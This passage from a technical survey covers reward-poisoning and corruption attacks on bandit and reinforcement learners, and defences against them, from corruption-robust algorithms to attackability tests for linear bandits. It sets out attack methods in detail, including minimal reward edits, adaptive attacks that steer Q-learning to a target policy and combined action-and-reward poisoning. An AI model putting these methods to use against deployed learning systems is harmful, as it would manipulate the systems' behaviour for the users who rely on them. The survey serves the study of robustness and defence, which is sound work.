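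BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in its bound. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and BARBAR has settled on the good arm. The attacker sets that arm's reward to 0 throughout one long epoch, for a total corruption of C. All arms now look equal, so in the next epoch the learner plays each of them about C times and loses about (K − 1)C in reward. Gupta and colleagues could remove the factor when the learner knows C, the smallest gap or the best arm's mean reward. They left open whether it could be removed in general.

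### One learner for random and adversarial rewards

An algorithm with no special provision for corruption removed the factor. In *Tsallis-INF* (2018), Zimmert and Seldin wanted a single learner with regret of order log T on random rewards and √(KT) on adversarial ones, without advance information about which kind it would receive. Their analysis also implied that the algorithm resists corruption.

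Tsallis-INF counts losses instead of rewards and draws its arm at random in every round. When it plays an arm, it divides the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm. A loss of 0.5 on an arm with a 1% probability therefore adds 50 to that arm's estimated total, which is right on average because the other 99% of draws add nothing. In its basic version, the learner plays arm i in round t with probability

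wᵢ = 4 / [ηₜ(L̂ᵢ − x)]², with ηₜ = 2/√t,

where L̂ᵢ is the arm's estimated total loss and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the losses are random and arm i has gap Δ, its total falls behind by about Δt, and its probability is then about 1/(Δ²t). Added up over T rounds, this gives about log T / Δ² plays, the same order as for UCB1.

The proof combines two facts about the regret. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, put it in a general form that covers any learner with the first property:

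1. On any losses, the regret is at most B times the sum of √(w/t) over all rounds and inferior arms, for some constant B, plus smaller terms.
2. On random losses, the regret equals the sum of Δw over the same rounds and arms.

Doubling the first and subtracting the second leaves a sum of terms 2B√(w/t) − Δw. Whatever w is, such a term is at most B²/(Δt), and adding these up over the rounds gives regret of order log T / Δ for each inferior arm. If someone corrupts the losses by C in total, the second fact is off by at most 2C, so the bound rises by at most 2C. Giving the two facts different weights improves this to

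Σ log T / Δ(a) + √(C · Σ log T / Δ(a)), up to a constant.

This bound measures regret on the altered losses. Regret on the clean losses is at most 2C higher, so it is of order C + Σ log T / Δ(a), with no factor K in front of C. The result is weaker than BARBAR's in that it covers only expected regret and assumes a single best arm. Zimmert and Seldin suspect that only their proof, and not the algorithm, needs this assumption.

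The table compares the three bounds on a problem with ten arms, a gap of 0.1 for each of the nine inferior arms, and C = 1,000. It omits constants and logarithms, so only differences in scale are meaningful.

| Learner | What limits the damage | Regret on clean rewards | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Slow copies overrule fast ones | (KC + 1) · Σ 1/Δ | 900,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Old data soon lose influence, and no arm is out for good | KC + Σ 1/Δ | 10,090 |
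| Zimmert and Seldin | The guarantee for arbitrary losses also covers corrupted ones | C + Σ 1/Δ | 1,090 |

Zimmert and Seldin also ran simulations in which the arms' mean losses rose and fell together while the gaps between them stayed fixed. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF's regret remained logarithmic. On ordinary random losses with means near 0.5, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB1.

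The √(KT) guarantee for adversarial losses holds at any level of corruption, but it doesn't make Tsallis-INF safe when C is very large, because it measures regret on the altered losses. Gupta and colleagues give an example with two arms whose rewards are always 1 and 0, in which the attacker swaps the two rewards in each round with probability 1/2. Each arm then appears to give a reward of 1 about half the time, so a learner that plays them equally has almost no regret on the altered rewards but a regret of T/2 on the clean ones.

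Researchers have since extended the budget approach to arms linked in a network, comparisons between pairs of arms, and groups of cooperating learners, as *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) describes.

### What drawing the arm at random achieves

These guarantees appeared in the same years as attacks that steer any no-regret learner with a small total change to its rewards. Both sets of theorems hold because they make different assumptions about the attacker. The attacks assume strong corruption, whereas the guarantees assume weak corruption, in which the attacker chooses the corruption before the learner picks an arm and it counts toward the attacker's total whichever arm is picked.

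In a BARBAR epoch of 100,000 rounds, a learner that plays ad A with probability 1% plays it about 1,000 times. An attacker who sees each draw can lower each of those rewards by 0.3, for a total corruption of 300, which lowers A's average by 0.3. With the same total, an attacker who must commit before seeing the draw can lower A's reward by 0.3 in only 1,000 of the 100,000 rounds. The learner plays A in about ten of those, so A's average drops by about 0.003. Gupta and colleagues prove that, in general, corruption of C over an epoch of N rounds shifts any arm's estimate by at most about 2C/N, beyond the usual sampling error, however rarely the learner plays the arm.

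Randomising the choice of arm therefore makes the attacker use up corruption in rounds where it has no effect. To keep BARBAR on an inferior arm, an attacker who commits in advance has to lower the better arm's reward in nearly every round. The total corruption C is then proportional to T, so a regret bound of order KC gives no useful guarantee. A deterministic learner such as UCB1 lacks this protection because the attacker can predict its next arm and defeat it with weak corruption of order log T.

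Randomising gives no comparable protection against an attacker who waits to see which arm is drawn, and it can even help that attacker. Some algorithms divide each loss by the probability p of drawing the arm, so a false loss is also multiplied by 1/p. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, point out that a strong attacker can leave rewards unchanged until the learner draws a rarely played arm, then alter that reward, which carries the greatest weight. An attacker who commits in advance cannot exploit this, because the arm is drawn only with probability p, which cancels the 1/p weight on average.

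BARBAR is vulnerable in this way. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analyses an attacker who reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner plays any arm but the target. If the learner's clean regret is at most of order (log T)^α and the target's mean reward is positive, the expected number of alterations is also at most of order (log T)^α, and the learner plays the target in at least a constant share of rounds. This result applies to BARBAR, whose expected regret is of order (log T)². The attacker doesn't need to know the mean rewards or which algorithm the learner uses, and every false reward stays between 0 and 1. When rewards are confined to that range, UCB plays each arm at least log(T/2) times on any sequence of rewards once T is large enough, so no attack can defeat it with corruption that grows more slowly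 than log T.

A learner that knows C can withstand strong corruption too. The widened intervals of Lykouris and colleagues still work because at most C units of corruption can enter an arm's average, no matter when the attacker chooses them. This is also consistent with the attacks, because such a learner has regret of order C even without an attacker, and the corruption needed to steer a learner can grow with its regret.

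Everitt and colleagues had used randomisation in a similar way in 2017, for learners without a second viewpoint. Their learner visits every state, lists those with a high observed reward, picks one of them at random and stays there. If the learner can stay in any state, high rewards are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. A learner that always goes to the state with the highest observed reward can end up with regret close to 1. Here too, the protection only works if the corruption is in place before the learner makes its random pick.

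### Learners that can verify some rewards

A learner can escape these limits if it can get some rewards that the attacker cannot alter. For example, an advertising platform might audit a sample of its clicks or receive them over a secure connection. In the model of Rangi and colleagues, the learner can check the reward of the arm it plays in any round and receive the clean reward. The strong attacker can alter every unchecked reward.

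Their simplest learner, Secure-ETC (explore then commit), checks every reward until it has identified the best arm with probability at least 1 − 1/T. From then on it plays that arm and ignores all rewards. Whatever the attacker does, the expected regret is of order Σ log T / Δ(a), the same as without an attacker, and the expected number of checks is of order Σ log T / Δ(a)². For two ads with click rates of 0.60 and 0.45, and with constants like those of UCB1, Secure-ETC would make about 10,000 checks in a million rounds and about 11,500 in ten million. It may occasionally keep exploring until the run ends. A second learner, Secure-UCB, has no separate exploration phase, and its regret and number of checks are of the same order.

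Checks work because the limits on learners without them all come from environments that the learner cannot tell apart. Examples are the reversed readings of Everitt and colleagues, the two arms made identical for C rounds, and the false bandit that an attacker builds around a target. A checked reward lets the learner tell the true environment from the fake one. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, it is an observation from a safe state, so the learner can trust it without a majority vote.

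Rangi and colleagues prove that if the number of checks grows no faster than (log T)^α for some fixed α < 1, some attack pushes the regret above order log T. A fixed limit of B checks also weakens the guarantee. Spread over K arms, the checks leave each arm's average uncertain by about √(K/B), and an attacker with no budget limit can make all the unchecked rewards uninformative. If the arms differ by less than this uncertainty, the learner may choose the wrong arm and lose the difference in every round, so its regret is at least of order T√(K/B) on some problems. Secure-ETC avoids this only because it may keep checking for as long as a small gap requires. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the total is at least of order T^(2/3) on some problems, or about 10,000 for a million rounds.

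Limited checks help more when the attacker also has a budget. Secure-BARBAR checks the first B/K plays of each arm and then keeps the arm's estimate within a narrow band around the checked average. Against weak corruption, the part of its regret due to the attacker is at most of order min{C, T/√B}, ignoring logarithms and factors of K. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, that part stops growing once C reaches about 10,000, but without checks it would keep growing in proportion to C. For strong attackers, Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result that requires the learner to know C, and they leave the case of unknown C open.

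## 2019 to 2022: Reward attacks on reinforcement learning with finitely many states

In a bandit, an attacker makes an arm look worse by lowering that arm's reward. In an MDP the learner compares Q-values, which also include the rewards that come later. The lead of one action over another in the same state therefore has two parts:

lead = (difference in immediate reward) + (difference in the expected value of the next state).

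Suppose a video site's home page shows either a clip, which earns 0.5 on average, or a trailer, which earns 0.2. Viewers of the clip go on to a page that earns 0.3, and viewers of the trailer go on to a film that earns 0.9, so the clip's Q-value is 0.8 and the trailer's is 1.1. An attacker who wants the site to show the clip can subtract slightly more than 0.3 from either the trailer's reward or the film's. Lowering the film's reward changes the site's choice on the home page without altering any reward there.

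Between 2019 and 2022, researchers developed reward attacks mainly for tabular MDPs, in which each state-action pair has its own reward. False rewards for one pair do not change the learner's reward estimates for other pairs, so the attacker has a great deal of freedom.

### Editing a fixed dataset

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that does not explore. It receives a log of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. From this log, it estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards, then computes the best policy for the estimated MDP. The attacker edits the rewards before the learner receives the log. Episodes have no fixed end, and the learner multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

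The attacker looks for the smallest edit that satisfies two conditions for every state s. Write π† for the target policy, R for the average edited rewards, P for the estimated transition probabilities and m for a margin of the attacker's choosing. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′)) for every action a, and

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m for every action a other than the target action.

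The upper line would normally contain the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The lower line makes the target action's Q-value the highest, so the attacker can use that value instead. The task then becomes a convex program with linear constraints, which standard software solves exactly.

If rewards can take any value, the attacker can install any policy by editing rewards alone. The attacker can choose any table of Q-values in which the target actions have the highest values in each state, then calculate the rewards that would produce it. For example, a table with a positive value m for every target action and 0 for every other action requires rewards of (1 − γ)m for target actions and −γm for the others.

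In the smallest experiment, the learner has two states and can either stay in its current state, for a reward of 1, or move to the other, for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has a Q-value of 9. The log contains one record for each state-action pair, four in all, and the attacker wants the learner always to move, with a margin of 1 between the Q-values. The best edit changes every record by 1, swapping the rewards so that moving gives 1 and staying gives 0. Subtracting 1 from all four rewards would also change every record by 1, but the learner would still choose to stay, because every Q-value would fall by 10 and the differences between them would not change.

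Ma and colleagues also tried the attack on small grid worlds, where a learner walks to a goal and is penalized for each step. In one grid, they changed the learner's route with an edit of size 2.64 (the square root of the summed squares), while the original rewards had size 21.61. In another, the learner preferred a nearby goal worth 1 to a distant goal worth 2. An edit of size 0.38 reversed that preference, while the original rewards had size 11.09. Apart from one large edit at the goal of the first grid, the edits were generally larger near the starting point, because rewards there affect the Q-values more.

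The last test used a simulated vehicle with continuous position and velocity, and a learner that can only produce policies linear in those quantities. The attack succeeded with an edit of 0.73 against 112.94, but the attacker had to choose a target policy that the learner could produce.

The sum of the absolute changes an attacker must make to a log's rewards grows in proportion to the log's length, provided each state-action pair keeps its share of the records. The log already contains all the rival actions the learner will consider, and the attacker has to outweigh them. An attacker who acts during learning has an easier task, because the learner soon stops trying the rival actions.

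### Teaching a policy during learning

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) covered both situations in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. Their learner tries to maximise its average reward per step in an MDP that runs forever, where every policy keeps returning to every state. The attacker knows the MDP but not the learning algorithm.

To install a target policy, the attacker has to make it better than every other policy. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to consider only the target's neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in a single state. With nine states and two actions per state, the target has nine neighbours, compared with 511 other policies in total.

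Take the neighbour that chooses action a in state s. If the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone, it has to lower the reward for a in s by at least

(neighbour's lead over the target in average reward + m) / (share of steps the neighbour spends in s),

or by nothing if this is negative. The division is there because the neighbour collects the altered reward only when it is in s. Suppose it leads by 0.02, the attacker wants a margin of 0.1, and the neighbour spends 5% of its steps in s. The attacker must then subtract 2.4. Alterations in rarely visited states have to be large.

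During learning, the attacker has good reason to leave the target's rewards unchanged, because it then alters rewards only in the o(T) steps in which a no-regret learner departs from the target, as in the bandit attacks of Jun and colleagues. In the two-state example, swapping the rewards would mean altering the reward by 1 at every step for as long as the learner kept moving. Leaving the reward for moving at 0 and lowering the reward for staying from 1 to −1 requires less total alteration in the long run, even though each alteration is twice as large.

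A longer version of the paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), tests this in simulated environments with four and nine states. When the attack also altered what the learner saw after target actions, the total cost grew linearly. When it did not, the average cost per step kept falling for UCRL, an optimistic no-regret learner. For a version of Q-learning that explores at a small constant rate, the average cost levelled off because that learner never stops trying non-target actions.

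Some attackers may find it easier to change the transitions between states than the rewards. In inventory management, for instance, supply and demand determine the next state. The attacker makes a rival action less attractive by raising the probability that it leads to a low-value state. This fails if the states do not differ enough in value. In the two-state example, a learner that always moves gets 0 reward from either state, so changing where staying leads has no effect, and staying continues to give 1 more reward than moving. In the four-state simulation, attacks on transitions alone became impossible for margins above 0.75, while attacks on rewards worked for every margin tested. Transition attacks are also harder to compute. For a chain of 100 states, computing one took about two minutes, compared with 0.6 seconds for a reward attack.

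### Attackers who do not know the environment

These attackers know every reward and transition probability in advance. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) argues that an attacker could conceivably have this knowledge in a small tabular problem, but would struggle to get it in large environments and modern deep learning systems. For example, a seller who posts fake purchases to rise in a shopping site's rankings knows little about the market and even less about the ranking algorithm.

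Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack for this case, assuming that many learners enter the same environment one after another. For the earliest learners, the attacker replaces every reward with a 0 or 1 chosen by coin flip. All actions then look equally good, and a no-regret learner has to keep trying each of them, because a learner that neglected one action would also neglect it in an environment where its reward was slightly higher than the rest. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions. For all later learners, it alters rewards so that the target policy would be best in every environment consistent with those records.

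The coin flips require a lot of corruption. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the total at order T log L + L√T for L learners of T steps each, ignoring further logarithmic factors. The average over all LT steps is small if L and T are both large. But the method needs many learners and cannot attack just one.

Rangi and colleagues attack a single learner by giving up on estimating the transitions. At step h of an H-step episode, whenever the learner departs from the target, their attacker reports the reward

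(low estimate for the target action) − m − (H − h) · (highest estimate − lowest estimate).

The estimates are confidence bounds on mean rewards, and the highest and lowest are taken over all states and actions. The last term is the most that the rest of the episode could make up, wherever the learner goes next. Against any learner with regret of order √T, the total corruption is also of order √T, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on H. Not knowing the environment multiplies this total by only about √(log T).

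However, the reported rewards can be extreme. If mean rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an episode has ten steps, an attacker with no data would report a reward below −19 at the first step. Many systems would reject such a number. Researchers have studied limits on the attacker that restrict the size of each alteration or the range of rewards that the learner receives.

### A limit on the size of each alteration

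Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker change each reward by at most Δ. Their learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and after each step updates the entry for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ + γ · (highest Q-value in s′)],

where α is the learning rate, r the clean reward and δ the attacker's alteration. The learner chooses its actions by the ε-greedy rule, exploring at random with probability ε. The attacker knows the MDP and can read the learner's table.

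An attacker who adds Δ to the reward at every step raises a Q-value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack limited to Δ per step can push the learner's estimates further than this from the true values in the long run, provided the learning rate shrinks in the usual way and the learner keeps trying every action. With γ = 0.9, the attacker can shift each Q-value by at most 10Δ. To reverse a lead of g in one action's Q-value over another's, the attacker must lower the first and raise the second by at least g in total, so Δ must be at least g/20.

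This reasoning gives the lower thresholds in the table. The right-hand column applies to a chain of five states where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost state, and to go right everywhere else.

| Limit on each alteration | What happens | Value in the chain |
|---|---|---|
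| Below Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest lead of a best action over the runner-up | The learner ends up with the best policy | 0.0069 |
| Below Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest lead of a best action over the target action | The learner cannot settle on the target policy | 0.0069 |
| Above Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest lead of a non-target action over the target action | Some attack makes the learner follow the target in all but finitely many rounds | 0.132 |
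| Above Δ₄, which has no simple formula | A faster attack, described below, also works | 1 |

In the leftmost state, the Q-value of going right exceeds that of going left by about 0.139. Multiplying this gap by 0.05 gives Δ₂, and multiplying it by 0.95 gives Δ₃. The theorems do not determine what happens when the attack limit is between these values, which differ by a factor of 19. In simulations, attacks succeeded with a limit of 0.1, which is below Δ₃, so Δ₃ is higher than it needs to be. However, the simulated learner had a constant learning rate, which the theorems do not cover. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the lower thresholds that designers can make attacks harder by choosing rewards that give the best actions a large lead in Q-value.

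The thresholds apply to the size of each alteration, not to the total. The attack behind Δ₃ uses a fixed set of altered rewards, which usually includes higher rewards for target actions. The attacker therefore alters the reward in nearly every round, and the attack cost is linear in T. As a result, the thresholds do not settle whether an attack with cost o(T) exists. Zhang and colleagues use the term "attack cost" differently, for the number of rounds in which the learner's table disagrees with the target policy.

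### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

The fixed attack is also slow. It is non-adaptive, meaning each alteration depends only on the current state, action and next state. In the chain, the learner must visit the leftmost state to learn to walk into the wall. But the altered rewards also teach it to go right in every other state, so it reaches the leftmost state only through a run of random moves to the left. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, each such move has a probability of 5%. Each additional state multiplies the expected wait by about 19.

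An adaptive attack also takes the learner's current Q-values into account, so it can teach the policy in a convenient order. Zhang and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. It picks the target state farthest from the start, which in the chain is the leftmost.
2. It alters rewards so that the learner heads for that state. Each alteration is just large enough to lift the action the learner has taken above its rivals, or to push it below them.
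3. Once the learner arrives, the attack teaches it the target action there.
4. It moves on to the next farthest state and leaves the finished ones as they are.

On the five-state chain, the non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 left the learner off target in an average of 9,430 out of 100,000 rounds, compared with 30.4 for the adaptive attack with a limit of 1. Zhang and colleagues then improved the adaptive attack with a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, cutting the average to 13. The comparison favours the adaptive attacks because their limit was five times as high. But non-adaptive attacks gained little from higher limits, and with a limit of 0.1 the adaptive ones were no better. To steer the learner this quickly, an attacker must be able both to read the learner's table and to make large changes to the rewards.

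When all attacks had a generous limit of 2, the number of rounds off target grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain for the best non-adaptive attack found, and linearly for the adaptive ones. In theory, the adaptive attack takes polynomial time in grid worlds if the number of states the attacker targets is at most about the logarithm of the total number of states. Its guarantee worsens exponentially with the number of target states. The evidence that non-adaptive attacks take exponential time is weaker. It consists of an upper bound for one such attack, the calculation for the chain and these simulations. Nobody has proved that every non-adaptive attack must be slow.

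A slow attack can still count as successful under the definition of attackability, because even an exponentially long wait is o(T) for a fixed environment and a large enough T. But with a dozen states, the wait could be longer than the time the system is in use.

### Rewards with a fixed range

If the reward is a click, recorded as 0 or 1, an attacker cannot report a reward below 0. Rangi and colleagues show that limiting rewards to a range like this can make an attack fail completely.

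The two-state example shows the simplest way this happens. Moving, the target action, already has the lowest possible reward of 0. An attacker confined to rewards between 0 and 1 can only lower the reward for staying to 0, which makes the two actions tie. Without the limit, a reward of −1 for staying would have been enough to make moving the better action.

A bandit attacker who leaves the target's reward unchanged faces this obstacle only if the target's mean reward is at the minimum, because any target that earns more than 0 looks better than a rival that appears to earn 0. In an MDP, the attacker may face it even when the target has a good reward. If the attacker lowers the trailer's reward from 0.2 to 0, the trailer still has a Q-value of 0.9 because the film follows it, while the clip's Q-value is only 0.8.

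The attacker could get around this by lowering the film's reward as well. Rangi and colleagues rule that out in general, because their attacker may interfere only when the learner departs from the target action. This restriction applies even in states that the target policy would never reach. They use a two-state example to prove that, for some environments and targets, no attack on rewards can succeed under this restriction.

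They also consider an attacker who leaves the rewards alone but replaces the learner's action before the environment carries it out. The learner then attributes the replacement's results to the action it chose. This attack can also fail, because the attacker has no worse action to substitute if the target is already the worst one. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives guarantees for such attacks, but only under an assumption that restricts the choice of target policy. If the assumption fails, the attack may require an amount of corruption linear in T.

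An attacker who can do both succeeds by carrying out the target action whenever the learner chooses a different one, and reporting a reward of 0. If the site picks the trailer, visitors see the clip, the site records 0, and the visitors go on to the page that earns 0.3. The trailer's Q-value now appears to be 0.3, against 0.8 for the clip. Since all actions lead to the same future, they differ only in their immediate rewards, and each state becomes an ordinary bandit.

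The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the environment. If the learner's regret is of order √T, both the number of replaced actions and the total change to the rewards are of order √T divided by the smallest mean reward of any target action. Both therefore grow as that reward approaches 0, and at 0 the target action again ties with the other actions.

No attack that works on all such learners can use much less corruption. Rangi and colleagues point to BARBAR-RL, a corruption-tolerant learner for episodic MDPs. When the attacker sees its actions, its regret is of order √T + C², where C is the total corruption. If C is o(√T), the regret is o(T), so the learner cannot have adopted an inferior target policy.

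### No test for a given environment

By 2022, research had shown that an attacker with no limit on the reported rewards could install any target policy in a tabular MDP, but that an attacker with limits sometimes could not. Rangi and colleagues proved that some environments resist limited attackers, but did not show how to recognise such environments. The thresholds of Zhang and colleagues apply to any given environment and target, but the gap between them is wide, and they do not limit the total change to the rewards.

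With finitely many states, part of such a test is easy. One can set the reward for every rival action to the minimum, leave the target's rewards unchanged, and compute the best policy. If the target is strictly better than every alternative, an attack of cost o(T) exists. Otherwise, the result rules out only attackers who never change the target's rewards. Calling the environment intrinsically robust would still require a proof that a standard no-regret learner withstands every other attack of cost o(T).

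The check also assumes that each reward can be changed independently, which is no longer possible once actions share features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues observe that research on reinforcement learning had no criterion for sorting individual environments into attackable and robust ones regardless of the learner. The criterion they published in 2026, which also recovers Δ₃, extends a test that Wang and colleagues had developed for linear bandits.

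## 2022: Which linear bandits can be attacked

All arms in a linear bandit share one parameter vector, so an attacker may be unable to lower the rival arms' rewards enough without also changing the target's. Wang and colleagues found a way to test whether an attack is possible by computing an attack margin, ε*, from the arms' feature vectors, the true parameter θ* and the target. The environment is attackable for that target if ε* is positive and intrinsically robust if ε* is negative, in which case LinUCB resists every attack with total corruption o(T). Wang and colleagues also class environments with ε* = 0 as robust, but an attacker can steer LinUCB in some of them.

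### A target that the attacker cannot install

Their example has three arms with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true parameter is (1, 1), so the mean rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants LinUCB to play the arm (0, 1).

If the attack succeeds, LinUCB plays the target in nearly every round. An attacker with a budget of o(T) can't change all those rewards by any fixed amount, so LinUCB accurately estimates the target's mean reward, which is 1. Because the target's features are (0, 1), its mean reward equals the second entry of the parameter. LinUCB's estimate of the parameter must therefore be close to (α, 1) for some number α, and the attacker can influence only α.

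Under the parameter (α, 1), arm (1, 2) appears to earn 2 + α and arm (−1, 2) appears to earn 2 − α. These rewards add up to 4 for any α, so at least one is 2 or more, and that arm looks better than the target. The attacker does best with α = 0, where both rivals appear to earn 2, the target trails them by 1, and the attack margin is −1.

Raising the target's reward would hurt the attacker, because the rivals' average reward would rise twice as fast. If the target appeared to earn v, the rivals' rewards would add up to 4v. The attacker would instead have to make the target's reward appear negative. Under the parameter (0, −0.1), the target appears to earn −0.1 and each rival −0.2, so the target is the best arm. But the attacker must then subtract 1.1 from the target's reward in almost every round, or about 1.1 million over a million rounds.

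If the environment had only the arms (0, 1) and (1, 2), the attack would be easy. Setting α = −2 lowers the apparent reward of (1, 2) from 3 to 0 and leaves the target's at 1, so the target leads by a margin of 1. Arm (−1, 2) prevents this because any false parameter that makes (1, 2) look worse makes (−1, 2) look better.

### How to calculate the attack margin

In general, the attacker needs a false parameter vector that agrees with the true one about the target and makes the target the best arm. (Later work calls such a false model a decoy and studies how it can trap a learner even without an attacker.) Write x† for the target's feature vector. The target's mean reward reveals only the part of θ* that points along x†, which is

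θ∥ = (x†·θ* / ‖x†‖²) x†.

The attacker keeps this part and adds a vector v of its own choosing. The attack margin ε* is the largest ε for which some v meets all these conditions:

| Condition | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| x†·θ∥ ≥ ε + xₐ·(θ∥ + v) for every arm a except the target | The target appears to lead every other arm by at least ε |
| x†·v = 0 | The target keeps its clean mean reward, so the attacker never needs to alter it |
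| ‖θ∥ + v‖ ≤ 1 | The false parameter is no longer than a true one could be |

In the example, θ∥ is (0, 1) and v is (α, 0). The limit is 1 because Wang and colleagues scale their problems so that no feature vector or true parameter is longer than 1. The example exceeds this, so it needs either smaller numbers or a higher limit.

This is a convex quadratic program. Each target requires its own, so checking every arm of a 30-arm bandit takes 30 of them.

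Without the length limit, ε* depends only on the arms' feature vectors and the target's mean reward r. Suppose some weighted average of the rival arms' feature vectors equals β times the target's. The same weighted average of the rivals' mean rewards is then βr, and the attacker can't change it without changing r. At least one rival must appear to earn βr or more, so the target's margin is at most (1 − β)r. Linear programming duality shows that the smallest of these bounds is achievable, so ε* is the minimum of (1 − β)r over all such averages. If no such average exists, the attacker can make the margin as large as it likes. In the example, the plain average of the two rivals' feature vectors is (0, 2), which gives β = 2 and a margin of −1.

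Under this rule, when every feature vector has length 1, every target with a positive mean reward is attackable. An average of different vectors of length 1 has length less than 1, so β is always below 1, and (1 − β)r is positive whenever r is. The attacker doesn't need v. Under the false parameter θ∥, every other arm appears to have a mean reward of r times the cosine of its angle to the target, which is less than r. θ∥ also satisfies the length limit, because it is never longer than θ*.

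Wang and colleagues used features of this kind in their simulations, with 30 random arms in ten dimensions, and redrew each environment until it was attackable. With so many arms, some average of the other arms nearly always lies along the target's direction, so a target with a negative mean reward is nearly always robust. About half of randomly chosen targets would be robust here. But in a system that scales its features to length 1 and learns from clicks, no ad with a positive click rate would be robust.

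### Robustness depends on the target and the permitted parameters

The table varies the example but keeps the true parameter at (1, 1), which has length √2. The smallest length limit that still allows the true parameter is therefore √2.

| Arms | Target | Length limit | Best false parameter | Attack margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 2) | (0, 1) | √2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| (0, 1), (1, 2) | (0, 1) | √5 | (−2, 1) | 1 |
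| (0, 1), (1, 2) | (0, 1) | √2 | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1), (1, 2), (−0.9, 0) | (0, 1) | √5 | (−1.05, 1) | 0.05 |
| (0, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | √2 | (−1.4, −0.2) | 1.2 |

With only two arms, the outcome depends on the length limit. The false parameter (−2, 1) has length √5. If the limit is √2, α can't go below −1, and the attacker can at best create a tie, with both arms appearing to earn 1.

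Wang and colleagues remark that dividing all the example's vectors by ten, which brings them below length 1, does not change the conclusion that the three-arm environment is unattackable. That is correct, but the choice of scale matters for the two-arm version. If the true parameter is divided by ten and the length limit is 1, the limit is equivalent to 10 in the original units, and (−2, 1) is well within it. Dividing by √2 also brings the true parameter within the limit, but the limit is then equivalent to √2 in the original units, and (−2, 1) exceeds it.

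The length limit of √2 protects only learners that use it to rule out longer parameters. The attack works against a LinUCB learner whose confidence widths allow for parameters up to length √5, because the parameter (−2, 1) then describes a possible environment. In the three-arm environment, learners don't need the limit to resist an attack with target (0, 1), because the margin is negative however long the false parameter is.

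A small change in one arm can also turn a robust environment into an attackable one. With (−0.9, 0) as the third arm, the attacker must choose α between −1.11 and −1. Above that range, (1, 2) looks at least as good as the target, and below it (−0.9, 0) does. The best α gives the target a margin of only 0.05.

The last row uses the same arms and true parameter as the first, but the attacker now wants the learner to play (−1, 2). The false parameter (−1.4, −0.2) keeps that arm's reward at 1 and lowers the rewards of (0, 1) from 1 to −0.2 and (1, 2) from 3 to −1.8. The attack succeeds because the target arm now appears better than the next best arm by 1.2.

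Arms (0, 1) and (−1, 2) both have a true reward of 1, while the best arm has a true reward of 3. An attacker who only wants to cause losses can therefore give up on (0, 1) and steer the learner to (−1, 2), and the learner still loses 2 in almost every round. Because robustness for one target does not keep regret low, a designer worried about regret has to run the test for every inferior arm.

Some environments are robust whichever inferior arm the attacker targets. The simplest have one-dimensional features, such as two arms with features 1 and 2 and a true parameter of 1. A learner that knows the first arm earns 1 can infer that the second earns 2, so the attacker cannot convince it that the second earns less.

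### A positive margin lets the attacker steer any no-regret learner

Wang and colleagues prove this with an attacker who knows θ*. The attacker solves the program to obtain the false parameter θ̃ = θ∥ + v. When the learner plays any arm a other than the target, the attacker replaces the reward with xₐ·θ̃ plus random noise. It leaves the target arm's reward unchanged, and the mean of that reward is the same under θ̃ as under θ*.

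The learner thus receives exactly the rewards of a linear bandit with parameter θ̃, in which the target leads every other arm by at least ε*. If its regret in this false bandit is at most R(T), the argument of Jun and colleagues limits its plays of rivals to R(T)/ε*. With features and parameters no longer than 1, replacing a reward changes its mean by at most 2, so, leaving the noise aside,

attack cost ≤ 2 · R(T) / ε*.

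Wang and colleagues draw fresh noise to make the false rewards look less suspicious. This noise adds at most a constant to the size of each alteration on average. An attacker could avoid this increase by shifting each clean reward by xₐ·(θ̃ − θ*), which keeps the original noise.

In the linear case, a single parameter vector must also fit all the false rewards. If an attacker lowers each arm's reward by a separate amount, as in an ordinary bandit, the results might not fit any linear model. Guarantees for linear bandits would then not apply to the learner's behavior.

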